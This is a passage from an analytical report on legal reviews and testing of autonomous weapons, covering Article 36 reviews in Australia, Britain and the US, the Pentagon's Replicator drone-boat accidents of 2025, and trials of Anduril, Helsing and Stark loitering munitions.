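Australia has published the most about how lawyers should review autonomous weapons. Copeland describes a revised guide that added a "functional review" of targeting software, which the military planned to trial for 12 to 24 months from 2024. Lawyers would advise designers at the start, judge the weapon before its use in combat, and then monitor it in service. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when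 they study or buy AI for a weapon. It also lists "robust Test and Evaluation" as a way to control risk, but prescribes no tests and does not mention the functional review.

None of the three governments routinely publishes its findings on individual weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige them to. Lawand and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most US reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, but SIPRI reported in 2017 that the records were classified because they contained secret information and companies' proprietary data. Practice may have changed, or the two accounts may cover different sets of weapons. If SIPRI is right, the secrecy partly protects the manufacturer and would make it harder for rivals or the public to find out that a firm had supplied weak evidence. Congress will see somewhat more because the Pentagon's annual report to it must now cover legal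 reviews.

### What the reviewers receive

British reviewers work from documents that the manufacturer and the armed forces provide, according to SIPRI. They also consult scientists, doctors, procurement staff and the companies that design the weapon. The Ministry of Defence may run independent tests to check the manufacturer's information, but it does not have to.

US policy does not generally specify what information the lawyers must consider or where it should come from. For nonlethal weapons, however, the military must supply data on their effects on people to support the legal review. SIPRI describes no similar requirement for data on how often a weapon's software misidentifies targets. Military tests, which Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons, could provide that data. But a review that begins before operational testing has to rely on whatever data exists by then, much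 of which is likely to come from the contractor.

The share of the information in a legal review that comes from the manufacturer varies with the weapon, and governments do not publish it. It is probably larger for AI than for a shell or a rifle. A government laboratory can fire a shell and measure the fragments, but with AI, the company may be the only party that has the training images and knows which errors its engineers have seen. Government testers have had similar trouble getting access to suppliers' software for pilotless aircraft.

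Lawand and colleagues advised giving reviewers the power to order any tests they need from government departments or outsiders. They warned that a buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's view that a weapon is lawful. Lieutenant Colonel Justin McClelland, whom Buchan quotes, explained that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality".

The US Army's 1979 regulation required the organization developing a weapon to run experiments when the Army's top lawyer asked for them. It mentioned wound ballistics, the study of how projectiles injure the body, which is more relevant to a new bullet than to a target-recognition system. Sweden's reviewers may ask for more information if they believe test results do not meet scientific criteria. But the right to ask for information is less useful if reviewers do not know which results are missing, and few lawyers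 are trained to judge an image-recognition test.

### A 2% error rate on the maker's images

Suppose a company sells target-recognition software for a loitering munition designed to attack tanks. On the company's test images, the software recognizes 90% of the real tanks and mislabels 2% of the civilian vehicles as tanks, which is its false-positive rate. (These figures are invented.) A reviewer has to decide whether an army could lawfully use the munition in a town.

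The reviewer first needs to know what else is in the town, because software with the same 2% error rate can be much more dangerous to civilians in one place than in another. Among 1,000 civilian vehicles and 5 tanks, the software would mark about 20 civilian vehicles and 4 or 5 tanks, so roughly four out of every five vehicles it marked would be civilian. Near a column of 50 tanks with 5 civilian vehicles around it, it would mark 45 tanks and, on average, 0.1 civilian vehicles.

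The number of test images matters too. If the company found 4 errors in 200 images of civilian vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. With 200 errors in 10,000 images, the range narrows to 1.7–2.3%. These ranges assume the images are independent. Ten thousand frames from a few videos of the same parked cars provide much less evidence.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 images show ordinary cars, with 50 errors, and 500 show buses, tractors and construction machines, with 150 errors. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the software mistakes 30% of the large vehicles for tanks, and towns have many buses. The reviewer should therefore ask for separate results by type of vehicle, and for images taken at night, through smoke and from the angle at which the munition would approach. The company should also show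 that it kept the test images out of the training data.

Still images also do not show how the munition behaves in flight. If it looked at the same bus ten times, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one error would be about 18%. Successive looks at one bus are not independent, so the real figure could be lower, and designers can reduce it further by requiring several looks to agree. Only a test of the whole weapon would show the real figure. The reviewer would also need to know whether the munition attacks without waiting for an operator's approval, and how far its warhead throws fragments.

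Even with complete data, the reviewer has no legal maximum error rate to compare it with. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points to Articles 50 and 52 of the protocol, which prohibit attacks when there is "doubt" about the legal status of a person or object. If four out of five marked vehicles were civilian, attacking any of them without a further check would be very hard to defend. But the articles do not specify how much doubt rules out an attack, and soldiers also misidentify targets.

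A cautious reviewer could approve a munition for open desert and forbid its use in towns. Buchan gives a similar example of an armed vehicle that identifies people accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a list of the conditions in which the tests support using the weapon. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer can recommend such limits but generally cannot impose them alone.

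The reviewer might instead require an operator to confirm each target. Testers would then also need to measure how often operators catch the software's mistakes, a test nobody ran for the Patriot.

Restrictions give the company a commercial reason to run better tests, because a munition is worth less to an army that cannot use it in towns. But if reviewers are likely to accept the 2% figure without questions, the company gains little by collecting images of buses. The cheapest remedy may be for the government to test the software on its own set of town images, which the company has never seen.

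### When an update needs a new review

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon no longer recognizes the tanks. Engineers could retrain the software in hours, but the enemy would then try something else. In the Army, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the headquarters office must conduct a new review. McKee and Colclough think that office cannot conduct reviews fast enough for a war like the one in Ukraine.

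Retraining may not require a new review, because the weapon's intended use is still to destroy tanks. But software that has learned to recognize tanks covered in tires might start attacking trucks that carry tires, and a reviewer would want to know that. Britain's wording is more likely to cover the update, because recognizing disguised tanks is arguably a new capability. Lawand and colleagues instead recommended a new review whenever new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects. This suits software better because it does not depend on how the program office describes the change, though someone must still collect the evidence.

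Buchan thinks only material changes should trigger a new review, and he rejects reviewing AI weapons throughout their time in service, which Australia's guide favors. In his view, a drone modified to be lighter and use less fuel needs no new review, but a program that guards a military's own computer networks does if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's. Neither example resolves the case of the tires, where the purpose stays the same but the errors may change. As with the senior review, a program office in a hurry has a reason to call such an update minor.

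McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in combat units conduct preliminary reviews, or letting regional commands review changes to a weapon that headquarters has already approved. They also want the Army to define when retraining counts as a substantial change. Delegation would be faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to judge complex AI. Lawyers could partly avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a set of test images and a maximum error rate for each type of vehicle. The unit could test every update on the images within hours and send only those that failed to headquarters. The set would need regular additions, since it would otherwise include only deceptions the enemy had already tried.

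### Whether the review can force testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to examine a weapon before using it. This duty covers small purchases as well as major programs, and no defense official can waive it. The article does not mention testing, but it can be read as requiring it, because a lawyer who does not know how often an autonomous weapon misidentifies targets has little basis for deciding when its use would be lawful.

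According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the system to defensive use or to stable surroundings, require constant human control, or reject it. Lawand and colleagues add that it is hard to justify buying a weapon without a favorable legal finding. A review with these powers could hold up a purchase because the evidence is too weak, which an ordinary program office often will not do.

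The reviews inspire less confidence in practice. SIPRI reported that the Pentagon tests weapons because it considers testing prudent military practice, and generally not because it believes international law requires it. In Britain, extra tests are optional. Secrecy prevents outsiders from learning whether the lawyers had adequate data. Buchan acknowledges that it has also raised doubts about how rigorous the reviews are, and whether some states conduct them at all. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argues that national reviews risk narrow interpretations and inconsistent results, and wants international rules on autonomous weapons. The US Congressional Research Service lists whether the current review process and legal standards are adequate among the open questions for Congress.

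The reviewers usually work for the same ministry that wants the weapon, which could put pressure on them when a delivery date is near. No published evidence shows that a lawyer in any of the three countries approved an autonomous weapon because of such pressure. Public accounts also include no case in which a legal review led to further tests of an autonomous weapon, but secrecy would hide both kinds of case.

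The objections apply more to how reviews are done now than to reviewing weapons at all. A government could answer most of them by giving reviewers the right to order tests and having its own scientists interpret the results. A company that has not agreed in the purchase contract to hand over its test data can refuse or charge for it later. Lawand and colleagues advised buyers to get all relevant data from the seller before the purchase. An Australian Department of Defence rule requires contractors to consult the department's lawyers about new weapons, but only if their contracts include that term. Australian Defence Magazine reports that companies bidding for Australian work will have to show how they identified and reduced legal risks. Suppliers would then have to consider the law while they are still competing for the work, when they have the most reason to agree to outside tests. But the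 lawyers would still need a way to check what companies told them about their own products.

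## Replicator and the Navy's drone boats, 2023–2025

Legal and senior reviews depend on test results, and a public deadline can affect how the Pentagon gathers them. On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025, the military had received only hundreds. In the four months before the deadline, three Navy tests of drone boats went badly wrong, and a towboat captain ended up in the water during one of them.

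### What the Pentagon promised and bought

Hicks wanted "attritable" systems, cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that an enemy finds it harder to destroy many cheap machines than a few expensive ones, and may spend an interceptor missile on a drone that cost far less. Pentagon officials confirmed some purchases, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and two flying drones from Anduril, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X. They kept most other details secret, and some members of Congress said they also had trouble getting information.

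The program was small by Pentagon standards. Officials asked Congress to let them move $300 million from other programs, obtained another $200 million for fiscal 2024, and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, led the effort, and the military services made most of the purchases.

Two former officials described the purchasing at an event on August 21, 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase, said the program bought drone boats and their software through commercial solutions openings. In these competitions, the military describes a problem, companies send short proposals, and the winners usually receive other transaction agreements for prototypes. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former deputy head, said Congress had also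 provided some money that could pay for either development or production. This flexibility saved time, but in principle it also meant that spending more on testing left less for the machines that counted toward the target.

Kumar acknowledged that Hicks's promise of thousands of systems had drawn attention away from software. "We all went to hardware", she said, but software turned out to be the harder problem. Allen said the team spent about six months, a quarter of the time available, collecting scattered military data it needed to develop autonomy.

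The Pentagon has not published a full count of its deliveries. Allen said that troops had received hundreds of drones by the time he left in 2025, and that manufacturers were still building thousands more under contract. Officials would not tell DefenseScoop the program's status or cost for its article *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress of "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a Harvard study, notes that DIU still reported in August that it was on track. An official who counted signed contracts could honestly say that, but Hicks had promised that the systems would be in the field.

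One of the boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies. It can carry 1,000 pounds and run autonomously or by remote control, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 while the military was still testing software to control them, a case of concurrency. If a factory builds 24 boats a month, a fault found three months into production is already in 72 boats. New software is fairly easy to install on all of them, but adding a missing switch requires work on each boat.

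BlackSea built the GARC, while Anduril and L3Harris, an established defense contractor, supplied competing autonomy software for it. The Navy can therefore change software suppliers without buying new boats. But no single company is responsible for some faults, because two products may each work alone and fail when combined.

Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat (passage reproduced in Isegoria, *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed vehicles, so its testing rules would not have applied to boats without weapons.

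### May: boats stop in the water

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Some boats rejected their inputs and went idle, which left them adrift among the other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked through the night, towing boats to shore until 9 the next morning. Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported the failure that November in the Wall Street Journal article *'We Do Fail … a Lot'*, which Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

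Stopping is often a sensible response when a machine receives commands it cannot use, and it may be the safest one on an empty range, but a boat that stops among other vessels at night becomes an obstacle to them.

The only technical cause made public is a problem with the software's configuration. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors blamed Anduril's representatives, complaining of continuous safety and security violations and writing that the company had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the configuration immediately. If the company did give bad guidance, that was a serious failure, because at this stage the government often depends on the contractor to explain how its product works.

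The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Anduril, which develops many of its products with its own money, answered the press coverage in a blog post that included the line "We do fail … a lot". According to DroneXL (2025), the company acknowledged test failures involving Lattice and called them an unavoidable part of development. Neither the Navy nor Anduril appears to have said publicly how they fixed the configuration.

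A test with 30 boats also gives less evidence than 30 separate trials, because one bad configuration can stop many boats at once. Even if all 30 had run well, the test would have shown little about how the software behaves in other configurations.

### June: a boat capsizes its towboat

On the afternoon of June 23, towboats were pulling GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test of the L3Harris and Anduril software. The GARCs' engines were in neutral, and the autonomy software was to stay off until they were well out to sea. Then a GARC running L3Harris software lurched forward. According to Manson, it sped up and slowed down on its rope, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat, and capsized it. The captain, who had no way to control the GARC, fell into the water.

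The GARC then turned and came quickly toward the overturned boat. The captain of a second towboat steered between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. The incident lasted three minutes, and the man was not seriously injured.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock keeping the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat at least 80 meters from every other object. A boat towed on a shorter rope cannot get that far from the boat towing it, and a harbor is full of objects within 80 meters. The distance rule may therefore have worked as specified and still have been dangerous for a boat under tow, which would be a failure of validation rather than verification.

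This reading does not explain why the GARC turned back toward the towboat, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and the one in July resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software.

L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had shown it could control equipment from different manufacturers. The statement addressed who made the mistake but did not explain why one mistaken message could start a boat under tow. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer a question about whether the cause was human or technical (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy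 had stopped the activity for a safety review and was adding procedures.

The program fixed the boats by adding a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. Confusion about modes had also contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003. Rival companies began sharing safety lessons as well.

### July and August: a collision and a failed rudder

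In July the Navy held a test off California to show its leading drone boats. A boat made by Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a GARC hit the right side of the Saronic boat, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. According to The Maritime Executive, the GARC approached at high speed and rode up on a wave just before it struck.

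Nobody has publicly explained in any detail why the Saronic boat stopped or why the GARC did not steer around it. The GARC's failure is arguably more worrying, because some boats in any fleet will break down, especially in combat, and the others must be able to avoid them. Reuters did not report which company's software was steering the GARC. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and no fix has been made public.

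Participants in another California exercise, in August, told reporters that a GARC's rudder failed and the boat drifted away. They also said that the software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. These identification errors bear most directly on weapons, because software must recognize objects reliably to select targets safely.

### What the military did next

After the July collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the pause. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Companies that expect to lose work after a public failure have a reason to prepare carefully for government tests. They also have a reason to blame someone else for the failure, particularly when a rival's software is running on the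 next boat.

The Navy unit that bought the boats, the Program Executive Office Unmanned and Small Combatants, also came under review. Reuters' sources said a series of setbacks had prompted the review and that the Navy might restructure or close the unit. The Navy had already dismissed the unit's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. Reuters did not connect that complaint to the boat tests. At a meeting in July, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg questioned whether some of the Navy's autonomous boats were worth their cost.

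In April the same unit had publicly praised a demonstration of the GARC's control software as "a major step forward". One good demonstration is weak evidence that the boats are free of faults that appear only under tow, in traffic or when dozens of boats operate together.

The Navy kept using the GARC. According to Defense News, a Navy drone-boat unit took GARCs to BALTOPS 2026, a large NATO exercise, and the boat can now escort ships as well as conduct surveillance. Its designers intended a narrower role, so earlier trial results may not cover the new work.

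### Whether the deadline caused the failures

The timing somewhat supports the claim that the deadline caused the accidents. Manson writes that pressure was building in June, when the deadline was less than two months away. Kumar described how haste could have contributed. To save time, she said, the Pentagon carried out steps in parallel that it normally takes in sequence, which required handoffs between teams that had not dealt with each other before. The June accident involved a gap between teams, since a person on the dock could unlock a boat while a crew on the water was towing it.

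The Switchblade, which had struggled in Ukraine, provides the best evidence that the deadline changed a decision. AeroVironment made newer models that coped better with electronic warfare, but the Army declined to buy them for Replicator because switching would have caused delays, according to people familiar with the program. People with knowledge of the selection said three of the dozen or so systems the Pentagon chose were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Other people familiar with the program said DIU did not rigorously test products before buying them. Kumar defended choosing some unproven systems as a deliberate bet on new companies, alongside purchases of weapons ready for mass production.

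The evidence is weaker for the boats. The Navy had announced that it would expand its trials around the Ventura and Channel Islands harbors between April and August 2025, and more trials produce more failures even if each trial is as safe as before. Nobody has published the number of trials, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the three days on which trials went wrong.

The technical goal was also difficult enough to cause trouble even without a deadline. Reuters reported that Ukraine's successful drone boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, while the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. Kumar said the problem becomes much more complex beyond about 30 systems, roughly the number in the May launch. People familiar with the program also blamed the military for repeatedly changing the boats' software.

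Defenders of the program reply that tests exist to find faults. "They're blowing up some boats," Kumar said at Brookings. "But that's what testing is." Hart, who wrote a book with the technology chief of the military software company Palantir, argued after the reports about Anduril that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield. She is not a neutral observer, but her point is sound. In June, testers found a dangerous weakness on an unarmed boat, and the program corrected it. The boats still carried no live ammunition, so the deadline had not overridden every precaution.

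A good test exposes a fault without endangering the people who run it. Factories have long used physical lockouts so that nobody can start a machine by mistake while someone is working on it, and the GARC needed one before anyone attached a towrope. Public information does not show whether the program left out the lockout button to save time or because nobody had thought of it. After the May exercise, the four sailors had warned of possible deaths, but their warning concerned Anduril's software, and the boat in June was running L3Harris's. The June repair makes an accidental start less likely, but it does not explain why the boat turned around. No comparable repair has been made public for the May or July incidents.

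The deadline therefore appears to have affected what the Pentagon bought and how early it worked on software. It could plausibly have contributed to the accidents, but no published investigation has established that it did.

### What auditors have published

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), the audit most relevant to these questions, is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. When the work began, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would examine how effectively the services and DIU had chosen systems to meet the needs of US Indo-Pacific Command, which would command US forces in a war with China. The Congressional Research Service had raised the same issue, asking whether the systems had enough range for the Pacific and could cope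 with its weather, which tests in a California harbor cannot establish.

GAO's public work deals more with management. In February 2025 it recommended that DIU set performance goals and measures for its current strategy and use the results. Without such measures, the easiest thing to count is the number of machines delivered, which doesn't measure whether they work. The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* summarizes a GAO audit that found the Navy needed to reorganize its uncrewed programs because crewed ships and aircraft took priority over them. The Navy agreed and had already begun to act.

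### The successors and their testing duties

In 2025 the Pentagon moved all of Replicator from DIU to a new body within US Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the move was meant to "ensure rapid procurement and fielding" of drones for particular missions. Two former defense officials warned the newspaper that the new structure could run into problems that Replicator's team had already worked through. The group is also working to a deadline. People familiar with the change said it had less than two years to deliver the drones the Pentagon says it needs.

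The group also has far more money at stake. The $54 billion reported in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) is more than 50 times the roughly $1 billion that the Pentagon sought for Replicator. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’*, the group focuses on larger attack drones, war games, and defenses against drones. Attack drones, unlike unarmed boats, fall under Directive 3000.09. Special Operations Command also has a duty to test the weapons it develops, which should cover the group as long as the group remains part of that command.

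The Maritime Executive reports that Congress provided $174 million for an autonomy test center in the 2025 budget law, along with $1.5 billion for small drone boats, $2.1 billion for medium ones and $188 million for research and development. The test center's share is about 4% of these four amounts combined. Purchase and research contracts can also pay for trials, so this share does not show that testing is underfunded.

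Hegseth announced the next body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30, 2026. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026). Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the team preparing it. Their memo of November 30 sets deadlines for issuing guidance to the services, discussing purchasing powers with Congress, and sending the president a candidate for commander by January 7, 2027. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. None of the milestones Vincent reported concerns testing.

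Bringing buyers and users together could help engineers correct faults sooner. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander whose staff spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing on drones the brigade had found very effective. But a command that both buys drones and fights with them could not test them as independently as the services' test agencies do. An outside organization would have to run its operational tests, and the published plans do not name one.

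## Weapons developed with company money: Anduril, Helsing and Stark

Anduril, whose software was running on the drone boats that stopped in the water in May 2025, develops many of its weapons before any government orders them. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset, founded the company in 2017. It sells drones, submarines and pilotless aircraft to the US and allied militaries as finished products, according to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. Anduril wrote in a statement to a House committee on China that it was "spending our own money" to produce autonomous weapons in large numbers. Two German start-ups, Helsing in Munich and Stark in Berlin, have also raised private money to build attack drones.

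### Who pays for a failed test

A company that develops a weapon with its own money has no military requirement to meet, so it has to guess what armed forces will want. Its investors pay for the design, prototypes and crashes, and they lose their money if nobody buys the product. The company therefore has a strong reason to find faults early. It can also change a prototype and fly it again the next day without asking a program office.

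But the company also controls the test data. Before a sale, the government sees only what the company shows it and what it learns from its own trials. A young company needs sales, or the prospect of them, to support its valuation and raise more money. DroneXL (2025) put Stark's valuation at $500 million about a year after its founding. A failure in front of customers could cost such a company far more than the repair. The company therefore gains from testing often in private but has less reason to welcome tests that outsiders watch. This is an inference from how these companies raise money, and no audit has measured it.

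Even a company that wants hard tests may struggle to arrange them. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms could not get access to test ranges with the conditions their products might face in the field. Some drones may therefore face heavy jamming for the first time in a war.

### Anduril's Altius and Anvil

Anduril's Altius-600M is a tube-launched loitering munition. The United States bought it for Ukraine in February 2023 through a military aid program, according to DroneXL, and Ukrainians stopped using it in 2024. Sherwood News, summarizing the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that the drone had proved vulnerable to Russian jamming. Ukrainian personnel also complained to Reuters that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

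Britain's defence ministry, however, said the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with Altius. Both accounts could be true, since the units may have flown different versions against different jammers. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, telling Reuters that the law restricts information about how well weapons work.

In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed during a US Air Force test. One fell 8,000 feet, according to press coverage listed in the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*. On the same day, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. Officials would have prepared the purchase well before the test, so the timing is weak evidence that they disregarded the crashes. The purchase was part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", so the government pays for some testing of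 a company-funded weapon after the sale.

In August 2025 an Anvil, a small drone that intercepts other drones, crashed during a test in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Luckey called the coverage absurd, saying the fire covered 0.0002% of the test site. He added that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is reasonable, since live weapons do start fires, but the percentage is odd. If 22 acres is 0.0002% of the site, the site covers 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon, so Luckey may have counted the airspace around the range. The size of the fire also does not explain why the interceptor crashed.

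Anduril gave its fullest answer in an essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", where it wrote that "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often" makes its critics' job easier and that it accepts this risk. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the failures in the press were a small part of that work. In one Altius trial, a software fault made the launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. Routine checks at a separate site exposed the fault, as a test program should. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that when a company disrupts an industry, people "look for ways to knock you down". Anduril did not deny that the failures had happened, though rivals may well have encouraged the articles.

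How much evidence thousands of tests a year provide depends on how many products and software versions share them. Suppose the company runs 3,000 tests a year on 12 products and updates each product every month. Each version then gets about 20 tests. If all 20 succeed, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. (These figures are invented, apart from the general scale.) Frequent testing helps the company find and repair common faults, but it does not by itself show that the version a soldier receives is reliable.

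Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) reports that a Black Hawk launched a group of the larger Altius-700 drones in August 2026, and that the drones found targets, exchanged data with one another and engaged targets autonomously. If no operator selected those targets, the drones would need the Pentagon's senior review before fielding.

### Stark and Helsing on the test range

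Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2 are also loitering munitions. Their software proposes targets to an operator, who decides whether to attack (Defense News, 2026), so the Pentagon would class them as semi-autonomous.

In October 2025, Helsing and Stark demonstrated their drones to the British Army at Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya, and to the German army near Munster. Stark brought four drones to Kenya and launched two. Both missed "considerably", according to a person quoted in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, and one drone's battery caught fire. The Financial Times reported that Stark's Virtus drone missed in all four attempts across the two countries. The Spectator reported that one drone lost control and crashed into woodland. Helsing hit five targets in the British trial and 17 in the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded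 War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, but its hit rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

In the German trials, the drones carried no live ammunition, and the army was also judging the software and instructing future operators, according to a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung quoted by Tobias Pflüger, a critic of the purchase writing for the antimilitarist group IMI. Some misses could therefore have been operators' mistakes. The newspaper also pointed out that Helsing's head of communications used to edit the tabloid Bild, which reported the Virtus failures and portrayed Helsing very favorably. That connection is a reason for caution about the comparison, though the Financial Times also reported Stark's misses.

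Stark's reply resembled Anduril's. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times," the company said. In a statement quoted in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, it described its approach as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". According to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025), Germany was planning within days of the reports to give Stark, Helsing and the established arms maker Rheinmetall about €300 million each.

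By December the reported results were much better. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said both Virtus and the HX-2 had hit probabilities above 90% in recent tests. He rejected the earlier accounts of poor performance. DroneXL (2026) places the tests at the army's Altmark training center.

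Four misses out of four were weak evidence that Virtus was useless, because they are compatible with a true hit rate as high as 53%. But bad luck cannot explain the gap between October and December, because a drone that hits 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. Either Stark had repaired the drone within about two months, which would be a success for its method, or the December trials were easier. Nobody has published enough about those trials to tell which. Breuer was also not a neutral judge, because his army wanted the drones quickly for its new brigade in Lithuania.

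According to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), the army itself apparently plans on a much lower effective hit rate under battle conditions, of at least 25%. For a better than 95% chance of at least one hit, a commander needs two drones at a 90% hit rate but 11 at 25%. Even 11 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the drones fail independently, and one jammer can stop several at once.

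### Helsing's drones at the front

Germany pays for the drones that Helsing supplies to Ukraine, so the soldiers who see them fail do not sign the contract. Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply 4,000 of its first model, the HF-1, which it made with a Ukrainian company. By November 2025 it had delivered about half, and some 40% of those were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to Kyiv Post, which summarizes Bloomberg's account of a presentation by Germany's defense ministry. The unused stock may mean that the drones worked poorly, since soldiers short of weapons seldom leave good ones unused.

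According to the same presentation, only 25% of the newer HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) adds that some AI components meant for autonomous control were missing, and that Ukraine had put off further orders. The German ministry responded that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Particle News' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*.

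Helsing disputed the story, claiming that front-line tests had succeeded and that Ukraine was buying more HX-2s (Chomsky, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). The company called the first officially documented hit rate "encouraging" but warned that it was too early to draw conclusions.

A Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry reported that the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%, according to Militarnyi's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper *WELT*. The main causes of the misses were unstable video, limited ability to pick up targets, and touch controls so rigid that operators had to make risky maneuvers in flight. Russian air defense contributed little to the misses. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 65%. That range is too wide to rank the HX-2 against other drones, but even its upper end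 is well below the 90% reported in the German tests.

After the failures, Helsing's staff went to the front with the Ukrainian unit. A soldier told WELT that several drones again crashed just after launch, and that the developers later called the experience a "cold shower". Few engineers on cost-plus programs see their mistakes so directly.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) followed another crew near Pokrovsk. The motor did not start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but the weather worsened, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew gave up. On a later mission, without the reporter, they hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike. The crew's commander said that the HX-2 could identify targets by itself but could not tell whether one had already been destroyed. He praised its speed, which makes it harder to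 shoot down.

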